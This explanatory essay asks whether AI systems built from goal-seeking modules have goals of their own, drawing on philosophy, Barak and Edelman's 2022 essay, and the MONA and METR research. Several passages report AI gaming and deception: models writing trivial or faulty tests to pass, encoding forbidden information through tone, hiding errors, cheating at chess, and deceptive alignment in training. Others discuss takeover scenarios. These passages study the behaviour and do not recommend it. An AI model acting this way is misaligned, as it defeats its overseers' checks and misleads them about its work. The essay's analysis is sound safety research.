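# Whether an AI system built from goal-seeking modules has goals of its own

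## What a goal is, for a part and for a whole

Many AI systems are made of parts. A program that talks to a user may call a search tool, a calculator or a chess engine and then use the answer. Some of these parts are very good at reaching one result, and people naturally describe them as trying to reach it, as when they say a chess engine is trying to win. Whether the whole system is trying to do anything is a separate question, and the answer may have little to do with its parts' goals. Writers on AI safety care about this question because they expect a capable system with goals of its own to treat people who get in its way as obstacles.

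A hypothetical chess tutor for children passes the position to a strong engine at each turn. The engine identifies the strongest move and scores the others. The tutor chooses whichever move keeps the game even, so that the child neither loses badly nor wins too easily, and keeps playing.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every position offers exactly two moves. In half of the positions the tutor is behind, and the strongest move also brings the game back to level. In the other half the tutor is ahead, so the strongest move would widen its lead, and the other move brings the game back to level. The tutor picks the levelling move 80% of the time in both cases.

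| Position | Share of positions | Tutor plays the levelling move | Tutor plays the strongest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor behind | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Tutor ahead | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| All positions | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Taken over all positions, the tutor plays the engine's favourite move no more often than a coin toss would.

### Terms

The engine is a *module*, a part that takes a problem from the rest of the system and returns a solution. The *whole system* is the modules plus whatever calls them and acts on their outputs. In the tutor, it consists of the engine, the code that chooses between the two moves, and the code that plays the chosen move on the board.

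A *policy* is the rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. The table above sums up the tutor's policy. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The engine's might give 1 to a win, one half to a draw and 0 to a loss, while the tutor's might fall as either player gains an advantage. An observer can watch a system follow its policy but has to infer its utility function or find it in the program. Many utility functions are consistent with the same policy.

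An outcome is a system's *goal*, in the broad sense, if aiming at it explains the system's behaviour well. A system pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake and a *subgoal* (also called an instrumental goal) because it serves some further goal. For the engine, winning a rook is a subgoal on the way to checkmate. It is less clear whether a level game is the tutor's terminal goal or a subgoal of keeping the child at the board, because the 80% figure fits either. The two possibilities would lead to different behaviour with a child who found level games dull and stayed only for the easy wins.

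Goals also differ in their *goal horizon*, which is how far ahead the intended outcome lies and how many other agents it involves. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI with short-term goals will supply most of AI's power. They call a goal long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world. Winning a chess game, picking stocks to maximise next week's return and designing a cheap bridge that can carry a given traffic are all short-term in their sense, whereas maximising a company's market value over a decade is long-term. Designing the bridge counts as short-term, even though the bridge must stand for many years, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Barak and Edelman care about whether someone can judge the work on its own merits now, or only after a strategy has played out.

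That line is blurry. A reader commenting under the essay pointed to Hamilton's outline for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The outline's usefulness was far from obvious until Perelman turned it into a proof. Barak and Edelman themselves call winning the "long-term goal" for which a game-playing program may sacrifice its queen, although a chess game is long only compared with a single move and is short compared with a political campaign.

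The *task horizon*, by contrast, measures ability. It is the length of the tasks a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. A coding program that does a week's worth of human work and stops when the tests pass has a long task horizon and a short goal horizon. The tutor could have a short task horizon and a long goal horizon, if each move takes only a moment's work but its aim is for the child to still be playing chess next year.

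Some writers think the two tend to occur together. *The Problem*, a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats solving problems over a long time horizon as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, because a system can only finish long tasks in a surprising world if it keeps returning to its objective after each setback. This claim about how capable systems turn out does not follow from the definitions, so it needs evidence.

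### Three accounts of having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built his account in *Intentional Systems* (1971) on the ways an opponent could predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent taking the *physical stance* would trace the machine's electrical state through to its output, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. An opponent taking the *design stance* would follow the program and assume that each part does its job, whether he takes the parts to be large (strategy-generators and consequence-testers) or tiny (transistors and switches). Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

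The opponent is left with the *intentional stance*. He supposes that the machine has certain goals, such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with some weight. From these goals, the constraints set by the rules of chess and the machine's information about the position, he works out the most rational move and expects the machine to make it. A system on which this method works is an intentional system. Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really has desires, and he treated the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person might take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman.

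An observer who takes this stance towards the tutor and assumes it wants to win will predict 80% of its moves while it is behind but only 20% while it is ahead. If the observer assumes it wants a level game, the figure is 80% throughout. As Dennett saw, an observer has to ascribe beliefs and desires together, so a weak move when the tutor is ahead could mean that it does not want to win, or that it wants to and missed the better move. The second explanation is hard to believe once the observer knows that the tutor consults a strong engine inside it every turn.

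Barak and Edelman say an agent has goal X if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve X, subject to other constraints or objectives. Their example is AlphaZero, a chess program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for winning). Experts often cannot see why it makes a given move, but by the end of the game they can often tell which subgoals it was pursuing.

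In a record of 100 of the tutor's moves, half from each kind of position, "it was trying to win" matches about 50 moves and "it was trying to keep the game level" matches about 80. A third explanation, "it was trying to win when behind and to give ground when ahead", matches the same 80 or so, but it is longer, so parsimony rules it out. If the record held only positions in which the tutor was behind, winning and levelling would tie at 80% and the definition would give no clear answer. Barak and Edelman also do not say how to measure parsimony, a gap that researchers have tried to fill with formal measures of *goal-directedness*, the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains behaviour.

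Both of these accounts can be applied without knowing how the system works internally. On a stricter view, a goal has to be an internal state that causes the behaviour. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) supplied much of the case for this view, though it is mainly about belief and knowledge. It starts from Dennett's anecdote about a chess programmer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for beating that program, but nothing in the program represented that aim.

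Cummins described four ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out early. It might have a rule for deploying its highest-rated piece and so construct the goal of deploying the queen while it runs, in which case it does have that goal. It might consider the lesser pieces first, reject their opening moves as too timid, and move the queen by default. Its tactics for controlling the centre might be so poor that good opponents regularly draw the queen out, and then, Cummins remarks, the goal is really the opponent's. Or it might contain an instruction to deploy the queen early and simply execute it, much as a rubber band stretches when somebody pulls it. Cummins denied that the program in this last case believes anything about early queen moves, because it has a disposition but nothing with that content is available to it for reasoning.

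The same distinction applies to two versions of the tutor. One stores a target score of zero and plays whichever move the engine scores nearest to it. The other has only an instruction to play the engine's second choice if it is ahead and the first choice otherwise. If both slip at the same 20% rate, they follow the same policy. For Dennett, and for Barak and Edelman, they have the same goal. On the internal-state view, only the first version is a good candidate for having that goal, because its stored target represents a level game and changing that number to a two-pawn lead would change its moves.

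The philosopher Christian List offers a way to state that causal condition in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He counts a mental state as a difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not act that way without the state, and would act that way with it in other similar circumstances. He applies this to the goal states of AI systems as well as to human intentions. He also takes a position between Dennett and the stricter view. He treats success with the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but he does not think agency consists in that success. This seems the most useful way to combine the accounts. If a goal predicts a system's behaviour well, that is reason to suspect a goal-like state inside it, though the two versions of the tutor show how the suspicion can be wrong.

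### Whether a chess engine has a goal

All of this assumes that the engine, at least, clearly has a goal, which not everyone accepts. MIRI presents Stockfish, a leading chess engine, as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. Nothing an opponent does can make Stockfish stop trying to win or "go easy" out of mercy, but it changes tactics at once when an opponent blocks a plan. For MIRI, goal-oriented behaviour requires only that a system persistently change the world to bring about a specific outcome, not that it have human-like desires. *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, uses "wants" in the same behavioural sense.

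The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* directly challenges this. It points out that after training, a chess program receives no reward for winning and no penalty for losing. The program does not know that the boards it receives come from the same game. It does not protest when the opponent makes an illegal move, bait weak players into mistakes, or seek out further games to win. These observations rest on an argument about utility functions. The program's choices among legal chess moves fit a utility function that favours winning. But countless utility functions agree on legal chess moves and disagree about everything else in the world, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" outside chess. Training on chess does nothing to select those few.

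A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied in the comments that chess systems are safe because they are narrow, with a very small set of possible outputs, and that this is no reason to deny that they pursue goals. The poster answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs, and expected that a language model trained to play good chess would not come to prefer chess or want to win at other tasks. The poster also defined a system as goal-oriented if its utility function has a simple description, and argued that "winning" is a poor description of what a chess program does in the real world because the program ignores so many actions that would help it win.

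Much of this dispute is about how widely a goal applies. The poster grants that "trying to win" explains the program's choice of chess moves very well, and nobody at MIRI claims that Stockfish schemes to get more games. The goal of winning by legal moves from the given position predicts a great deal, whereas an unlimited goal of winning predicts behaviour that no ordinary engine shows. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports a study in which some language models set to play against Stockfish did cheat to win. For a module inside a larger system, the limited goal is the one that matters, and the poster is right that we can't infer from it what the larger system will do.

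Since a chess engine is a program whose code anyone can read, one might also doubt that we need to talk about goals even to describe its play. Dennett argued in 1971 that we can predict a chess computer's moves by attributing goals to it when no other method of prediction is manageable. List disagrees about this example. He argues that we can describe the chess computer as a function from each board position to the next, without mentioning choice or aims. Since that description is available and arguably simpler, he thinks calling the machine a choice-making agent over-interprets it. He adds in a footnote that if we need the engine's objective function to state the mapping, we may not have removed choice from the description after all.

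The footnote deserves more weight than List gives it. Nobody can write out the mapping for all positions. A person can get the next move from the code only by running it, which amounts to having the engine choose the move. A player who assumes that the engine is trying to win can at least rule out moves that would lose the game. This prediction is loose because, as Dennett noted, a human weaker than the machine will often fail to find the best move. The same assumption gives a much firmer prediction of the result, since an amateur who cannot predict any of the engine's next ten moves can still say who will win.

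### Four combinations

If modules can have goals in this limited sense, a part and its whole can stand in four relations.

In some systems, only the parts have goals. For example, a screensaver might run two copies of a chess engine against each other. Each copy plays to win, but the screensaver as a whole favours neither side. We can predict what it does by knowing that it runs the copies in turn, and attributing a goal to it would not improve the prediction.

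*Only the whole has a goal.* In a later passage that List quotes, Dennett describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. The person votes, turns up for work and keeps promises for reasons that no cell has.

*Part and whole have the same goal.* In the "advanced chess" tournaments of the 1990s and 2000s, humans played with the help of engines. The engine searched for winning moves, and the team as a whole was also trying to win. Barak and Edelman recall that such teams consistently beat engines playing alone.

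*Part and whole have different goals.* The chess tutor goes easy in most positions where it is ahead, but the engine inside it never does. Companies may be another example, since economists commonly model a firm as an agent that maximises profit, regardless of what its engineers are trying to achieve when they design a bridge. Different goals need not conflict. The tutor relies on the engine always searching for a win, because it uses the scores from that search to identify a move that leaves the position level.

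It can be hard to tell these apart by watching. A tutor that always happened to be behind would look like a human-engine team, in which the part and the whole both aim to win.

### Levels of description

List argues that a correct low-level description of a system does not make a high-level description incorrect. He is answering the complaint that AI systems are really just algorithms, which is closely related to the objection that the tutor is only an engine and a few lines of code, with nothing left over to have a goal. A human being is a biophysical system in which neurons fire, and that description is right for some medical purposes, but it will not explain why people vote as they do. A computer is electricity moving through microchips, but no software engineer could work without also describing it as running applications. List also places free will at the higher level. If an AI system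 has free will, it belongs to the system as a whole and not to the device that runs it, just as the person, and not the person's brain, chooses freely.

The objection is also too broad, because it applies equally to the engine, which is nothing but arithmetic on board positions. Anyone who uses it to deny that the tutor has a goal must also deny that the engine has one.

List's levels are fine-grained and coarse-grained descriptions of one system, whereas a module and its whole are different things, each of which can be described in terms of goals. List's point still applies, because the two descriptions answer different questions. It can be true of the same turn that the engine returned a rook capture because it was looking for the strongest move, and that the tutor pushed a pawn instead because it was keeping the game level.

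This removes an obstacle but gives no positive reason to think that any particular whole has a goal. List's test for one is fairly demanding, since he would attribute choice-making agency only where that clearly explains more than the alternatives. The tutor may well fail this test. Its rule for selecting moves from the engine's scores fits on one line, and a person who has read that line can predict the tutor's moves, apart from slips, without referring to what it is trying to do. The tutor easily meets Barak and Edelman's definition, however, because keeping the game level is the shortest good account of its moves.

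## The argument that short-term modules are enough

Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay defines goals as part of an argument about a scenario they call loss of control, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals that conflict with human interests and become powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity. They accept that a future system may far outperform every living person across many fields, but they doubt that such power must come with long-term goals. If modules with short-term goals can do nearly all useful work, people who use those modules may be a match for any system with long-term goals.

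### Two hypotheses

For loss of control to happen, they argue, two hypotheses must both be true:

- A powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
- In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Barak and Edelman argue that a single dangerous AI system would face people who already use short-term AI to write code, find security holes and monitor other AIs. This is their answer to the objection that one such system would be enough for the scenario, which would make the hypothesis about key domains stronger than necessary. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both firms can use the same short-term modules, so the outcome depends on how much a long-term AI adds when it runs the firm.

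They accept the first hypothesis for the sake of discussion and argue almost entirely against the second. So even if they are right about everything, an AI system built from short-term modules might still have a long-term goal, though it wouldn't win.

### Diminishing returns at long horizons

The most important of Barak and Edelman's six claims is that skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one looks. Their example is weather forecasting. Heavy computation predicts the next few days much better than simple rules do, but further ahead even the best forecast drifts towards the long-run average and that advantage disappears. They think business and politics are similar, because outcomes depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. A chess engine can sacrifice its queen on the basis of an enormous tree of moves and replies, but they see little evidence that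 a company strategy based on that kind of calculation would work.

Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

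This is weak evidence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if executives also need charisma, luck and emotional intelligence, their average test score will be modest even if every extra point helps, because few people are exceptional at everything. Edelman agreed in the comments that this might be the weakest point in the article. He added that even if smarter executives perform better, short-term AI might fully substitute for the extra intelligence.

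Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, disputed the weather analogy. In a system that stays within a fixed range of states, information about today eventually loses its predictive value. But technology and economic output have grown over long periods without settling into such a range, so a better planner could gain by looking further ahead. Barak replied that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such trends and that the rest is noise in the long run. The claim depends on how close human planners are to the limit, which neither of them showed.

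A planner could also respond to an unpredictable future by accumulating money and influence, which help with almost any goal and don't require detailed forecasts. When a commenter raised this, one of the authors asked why an AI without superior foresight would be more likely to take over this way than ambitious people using short-term AI. The coordination and deterrence that restrain such people might restrain the AI too.

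That answer relies on the short-term modules staying on the human side. A critic in the comments warned that AI systems charged with defending people might join in against them. Edelman asked whether this assumed that those systems had long-term goals, and the critic said it did. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can get powerful modules that have only short-term goals.

### Where short-term modules would come from

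Short-term modules might be extracted from a system that has long-term goals. Barak and Edelman mention research on AlphaZero's internal representations, and note that some of AlphaZero's components inspired improvements to the Stockfish chess engine. They add that checking a solution is generally easier than finding it, so a complex system might justify its results to a simple verifier. The critic replied that it was unclear how to extract such modules even in principle, and did not find the Stockfish case convincing. Edelman agreed that extraction was more likely than not to be extremely hard.

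Even a successful extraction would not show whether the original system had goals. Someone could take the engine out of the chess tutor, and it would play strong chess by itself, but the tutor would still have been keeping its games level. Barak and Edelman's claim starts from a system that has long-term goals. If the extraction worked, people could have that system's skill without its goals.

Their third claim is that a system cannot improve itself without limit just by rewriting its own code if its performance depends on data and computing power according to fixed scaling laws. The critic doubted that this changed much, and conservatively estimated that doubling research effort cuts the computation needed for a given result to a quarter. The dispute is about how quickly a system could become powerful, and has little bearing on its goals.

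The other three claims are about training. Suppose that in reinforcement learning the reward arrives only after H steps, and that each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − p)^H. If p is 5%, that is about 60% for a 10-step task and 0.6% for a 100-step task, so a system training on the longer task would almost never see a success to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem because chess allows few moves in any position, and because the program could go back to a position and try a different move, which a company cannot do with last year's decisions.

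Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. They also doubt that a system would learn very much after training. A worker reads perhaps 2 million tokens a year, while they expected training to use about a trillion. The worker would need 500,000 years to read that many, although they give the figure as 5 million years.

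Finally, they claim that a long-term goal will *necessarily* emerge from short-term training only if the goal is correlated with the training objective or causally related to it. They admit in a footnote that a system might acquire a long-term goal by accident. This possibility does little harm to their case, because they are arguing against the hypothesis that every powerful system in a key domain will have long-term goals, but it matters a good deal when asking whether one particular system has them.

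The critic described one way such accidents could become common. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well in training, because training might change that goal if it scored badly. A system that scores well could therefore have any of a wide range of long-term goals, but only a narrow range of short-term ones. Researchers call this possibility *deceptive alignment*, and the critic gave it a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem without a simple fix. Edelman replied that a system with the right short-term goal should usually learn better, because training improves it directly over many examples, whereas a system with some other goal has to work out how to score well each time. He also noted that deceptive alignment would have to arise almost every time to establish the hypothesis about key domains. The critic accepted that inconsistent deception would be much less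 dangerous, but warned that developers might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive.

### The faulty test and the endless "blah"

Barak and Edelman illustrate their final claim with an AI software developer. In training, it writes programs for tasks specified by tests and earns a reward if a program passes. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. One possible worry is that it would write a faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and then collect high rewards on later tasks that the test had made easy to pass.

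Invented figures for ten tasks show the temptation:

| Strategy | Reward on first task | Reward on each later task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an honest test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Write a faulty test | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9.2 |

A system that maximised the total reward would write the faulty test. But Barak and Edelman say the worry is unfounded, because training maximises the reward for each task separately, and the faulty test would earn 0.2 on the first task instead of 0.8.

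They think existing models are already evidence for this. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained to predict the next token of text that people had written. It generates long passages one token at a time. If it wrote "blah" over and over, the first few repetitions would score badly because they would be very unlikely text. After ten or so, each further "blah" would be easy to predict and would score well. A model that maximised its total score over a long passage might therefore repeat "blah" despite the low early scores, but GPT-3 does not do this.

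The example supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's. GPT-3's training never rewarded it for a passage it wrote, so that training could not have taught it to sacrifice early tokens for later ones. A model that developers train on the results of its own long outputs could learn to do so. Barak acknowledged in the comments that if developers kept adjusting the coding system while it was in use, it might "take the hit" and write bad tests that would be easy to pass later.

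### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler had made a related case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected developers to keep building AI systems for particular jobs until these services could together perform any task, including developing new services. Each service would deliver a bounded result using bounded time and resources. AI could then exceed human ability in every field, and speed up its own progress, without anyone building a single agent that pursued goals in the world at large. Drexler also argued that a system of services is not equivalent to one utility-maximising agent.

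Drexler mainly argued that such an agent is unnecessary, because services could do whatever people might want it for, including strategic planning. Barak and Edelman assume someone has built the agent anyway and ask whether it would defeat people who have short-term AI. Their answer, unlike Drexler's argument, depends on the claim about diminishing returns at long horizons.

### Short-term modules in a loop

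People can also combine short-term modules to serve a long-term goal. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay described a system that writes a plan for earning as much profit as possible in the long run, carries out the first step, and then plans again. Writing a good plan is a short task. Developers could train a module to imitate plans written by human experts, without needing a reward that arrives years later, so the argument about vanishing training signals does not apply. The whole system would behave as if it were pursuing long-term profit, even though no module needs a long-term goal.

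A developer could build the chess tutor with a planning module that works out, every evening, which lesson would make the child most likely to still be playing chess in a year. Another module would give the lesson, with the engine supplying moves as before. The planner could keep no record of its earlier answers. By Barak and Edelman's definition, this tutor would have a goal a year away, because the simplest explanation of a year of its lessons is that they aim to keep the child playing chess. They write that machines with only short-term goals "cannot by design have any long-term goals", which may be true of the planner and the engine but is false of the tutor.

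One author replied that the looping system was an interesting middle ground, since it responds to predicted rather than actual long-term results, but that it seemed closer to a long-term agent, which concedes the main point. The author also questioned the commenter's suggestion that the system would not plan in advance to take power from people. If the planner can predict that taking power would raise profits, it seems likely to include that in the plan.

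In another exchange, a reader asked Barak whether he was predicting that AI in, say, 2026 would be unable to operate mostly autonomously for long periods. Barak expected long-running systems to consist of pieces that make progress people can follow. A self-driving car could get from New York to Los Angeles by splitting the journey into many short drives, and nobody would train it by sending it out repeatedly and rewarding it only for reaching Los Angeles. Splitting the journey may well make the car easier to supervise, but the car's destination is still Los Angeles.

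Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes deliberately chaining short tasks together. The method is meant for AI models that aim only to do well on checks made soon after they answer, and so may forecast distant events poorly. To forecast a price 12 months ahead, a developer would ask the model each month to predict the forecast it will give a month later. The developer would reward each forecast for how closely it matched the next one, and would check only the last against the actual price. The chain would produce a 12-month forecast from tasks that each last a month.

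The loop also complicates the comparison between the two firms. A commenter noted that Jeff Bezos could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports in a day, while an AI running Amazon might read millions of times more. If the human executive relies on AI to analyse everything and write summaries, either the executive's reading speed limits the firm or the AI's analysis determines its strategy. The commenter argued that in the second case the firm has built a long-term planner from short-term components.

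Another reader doubted that the human-led firm would get as much out of its modules, because people find that ChatGPT does not reliably do what they want. A long-term AI might avoid this problem if the same abilities were built into it instead of in a separate program. This is a guess about systems that nobody had built, but if it is right, the two-firms comparison is wrong to assume that both sides can use short-term skills equally well. A different commenter thought people would have an advantage, because others may be more willing to trust and cooperate with a human who has AI advisers than with an AI acting alone. Barak agreed that trust would favour human leaders.

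Developers might even lengthen a module's goal horizon without meaning to. *Mechanism 1*, a long comment on the essay, describes a hypothetical company that trains an AI to write software. The company could have people assess the code and the AI's explanation without running the code, or run it and reward good results in the first hour. Rewarding results probably produces better software, but it also rewards code that hides errors or fakes user reports. Suppose the company discovers some of this tampering weeks later and trains the AI against it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would discover within weeks. In the second case, the company has lengthened the AI's goal horizon while trying to correct a short-term fault.

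The commenter's "wild guess" was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind. A co-author replied that hiding tampering so well would be very difficult, and that companies would respond once the tampering hurt their business. Barak suggested keeping training separate from use, so that the AI would have no stake in what happened to its code.

### A test of step-by-step reward

A commenter suggested picking a task with a long horizon and trying to solve it with systems trained only over a shorter one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), leaves out the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement, made at the time, of how useful the action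 will be in future. David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that later rewards then no longer feed back into the current action. Training therefore does not encourage the system to arrange a later payoff for itself.

One of their experiments closely resembles the coding example in Barak and Edelman's essay. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received programming problems in ordinary English and worked on each in two steps:

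1. It wrote tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but ignored whether they covered the whole problem.
2. It wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

The model could cheat by writing correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same output. Farquhar and colleagues trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The two methods differed only in whether the reward for the program also affected how the model learned to write tests.

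With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests and then programs that passed them without solving the full problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on high-quality tests it had not seen. The MONA model earned lower rewards and did better on those tests. Both models tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

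This supports Barak and Edelman's central point, because the cheating disappeared when each step was trained on its own reward. It also shows that the worry they called unfounded is justified under another common way of training. The experiment differs from their example in two ways. Their faulty test lowers the system's reward at first, whereas the trivial tests in the experiment did not, and the benefit came one step later in the same task instead of on future tasks.

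Another experiment shows how easily the protection can fail. The model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

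The researchers then changed the source of approval for the rewriting step. A fixed copy of the decision-making model made a loan decision from each summary, and the result became the approval score. The hidden signals came back. The module was still trained over a single step, but its reward now contained information about what happened afterwards. Training a module over a single step therefore does not guarantee that it serves only short-term ends.

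MONA also has a drawback, because a system trained this way learns only those long-range strategies whose value its overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. In a simple grid world where a program could block a camera to collect a reward twice, looking further ahead in training tended to improve performance but also made this cheating more likely. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct.

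The experiments measured behaviour under different incentives and did not look for goals inside the models. MONA cannot prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers. It also does not guarantee that a model will avoid cheating over several steps, because the model may have picked up that tendency elsewhere. In a MONA system, the foresight comes from the overseer, so the overseer and the model together can work towards a distant goal even though training never rewards the model for reaching it.

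### Longer tasks since 2022

When Barak and Edelman wrote, they could say that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. By early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues described multi-step reinforcement learning as an increasingly common way to train systems based on language models, and it is now central to training the most capable ones.

The task horizons of AI systems have also grown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months after the essay appeared. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with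 its current tasks. In June it published figures for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

These results most weaken the claim that training signals vanish as tasks get longer. The formula is still correct, but its result depends on how often a step leads to a dead end. If that happens 0.1% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 90%. A model that has already learned a great deal from text may start with a low enough error rate for reinforcement learning to work. Developers can also reward intermediate progress, as Farquhar and colleagues did by scoring the tests before the program. The prediction that developers would train powerful systems on short-term objectives now looks only half right, because developers still begin with next-token prediction but then add reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

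METR's findings do little to weaken the claim about diminishing returns. Its tasks have results that someone can check when the work is finished, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at tasks like that. Success on them doesn't show that an AI would run a company better than a person over ten years. Barak and Edelman's claim that long-term goals need some link to the training objective also still stands, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2022. If developers reward a system for the outcome of many hours of work, a goal that spans those hours is linked to the training objective.

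None of this shows that goal horizons have grown by the same amount. Two coding systems could both complete 16-hour tasks half the time but have different goals. One might do each task as well as it can and have no preference about the next, while the other sometimes leaves a weakness in the tests so that next week's work will pass more easily. If the weakness does not affect the current result, METR will give both systems the same score, even though only the second has a goal that extends beyond the current task.

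## What the design of a program shows

The tutor's moves could not show whether it pursues a level game for its own sake or to keep the child playing, but its code might. If another routine checks each week whether the child has come back, and changes the target score if not, then the level game is a subgoal of keeping the child playing. If nothing in the program revises the target, the code contains no further goal for the level game to serve. The developer may have wanted to keep children interested in chess, but that would be the developer's goal, not the tutor's.

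### Reading a module's job from its caller

In an example from the AI safety literature, a robot has to move object A into storage, but object B is in the way. The robot's program is a hierarchy of routines. The top routine plans to grip A, a lower one determines that B must move first, and one below that has the task of gripping B. Before the robot grips B, it turns on a radio.

The gripping routine has four parts:

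1. A record of the current state, in which the robot is not gripping B.
2. A goal state, in which it is.
3. A planner, which takes the state and the goal and suggests a plan. In this case the plan is to turn on the radio and then grip B.
4. A loop, which runs suggested plans until the robot has reached the goal state, and which tests whether each plan would bring that state closer.

The radio does nothing for the grip, but whether that makes the planner bad at its job depends on what its job is. The names in the code ("State", "Goal", "Suggested plans") are one clue, but not a very reliable one, because a programmer can call a variable anything. If the tutor's programmer renamed its target score "win" and left the value at zero, the tutor would play exactly as before.

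The loop is better evidence. It stops only when the robot has gripped B, so even a reader who can't interpret the names or see inside the planner can work out that the planner is there to get B gripped. The test on each plan supports the same conclusion. If the loop stopped only when the radio was on as well, the robot might behave the same way, but having the radio on would then be one of the routine's goals.

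Whether the planner does its job well depends on code higher up. Turning on the radio is a waste if the top routine ranks plans with fewer steps higher, but not if it ranks plans higher for leaving the radio on. The gripping routine looks the same in both cases, because the top routine has not passed its ranking rule down. A program that can modify itself is even harder to interpret, because a step that looks useless may be there deliberately. A routine that monitors resource use may have found the radio step and left it in because it uses too little to be worth removing, or a routine that favours music may have added it.

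A reader has to look at the code that calls each module to find out what the module is for, and then use those findings to estimate the purpose of the whole program. Routines that assess or rewrite other routines are especially informative, since they determine what counts as an improvement. Some programs will still fit several goals equally well.

The engine's own code searches for a win, but the tutor's code uses only the engine's scores. By this method, then, the engine's job inside the tutor is to score every move accurately. A very strong engine could be bad at this job. To save time, it might stop examining a move as soon as the move looked worse than the best one so far, but the tutor often needs an accurate score for a worse move.

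### When every module succeeds and the whole does badly

Computer scientists who work on hierarchical reinforcement learning have made the relation between a module's success and the whole system's success precise. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, described a method for training a program made of subroutines. The programmer divides the task into subtasks and gives each one three things:

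- a condition for when the subtask ends
- a set of permitted actions, which can include calling other subtasks
- a *pseudo-reward*, which tells the module how desirable each possible final state is for that subtask, and which the module receives during learning on top of the ordinary reward.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that must pick up a passenger and deliver them somewhere else. Each action subtracts 1 point and a delivery adds 20. The top-level task calls "Get" and then "Put", and both of them call "Navigate", which drives the taxi to a given location. Suppose the taxi is one step from the passenger and will need eight actions to make the delivery after the pickup. The value of the situation is −1 for the drive, −1 for the pickup and 20 − 8 = 12 for the delivery, or 10 in total. The program stores these amounts at different levels. Neither Navigate nor Get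 stores any value for the delivery, which shows that delivering the passenger is a goal of the whole task and not of those two modules.

Two standards describe how well such a program has learned. Its policy is *recursively optimal* if each module does as well as possible at its own subtask, given the policies of the modules it calls. The program's policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy.

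Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a target in the next room. An exit module gets the robot out of the room, and a second module takes it to the target. The table uses invented distances to keep the arithmetic simple. The robot loses 1 point for each step, and the last two columns give the exit module's score under two pseudo-rewards.

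| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from door to target | Total steps | Score if both doors earn 0 | Score if the doors earn −8 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
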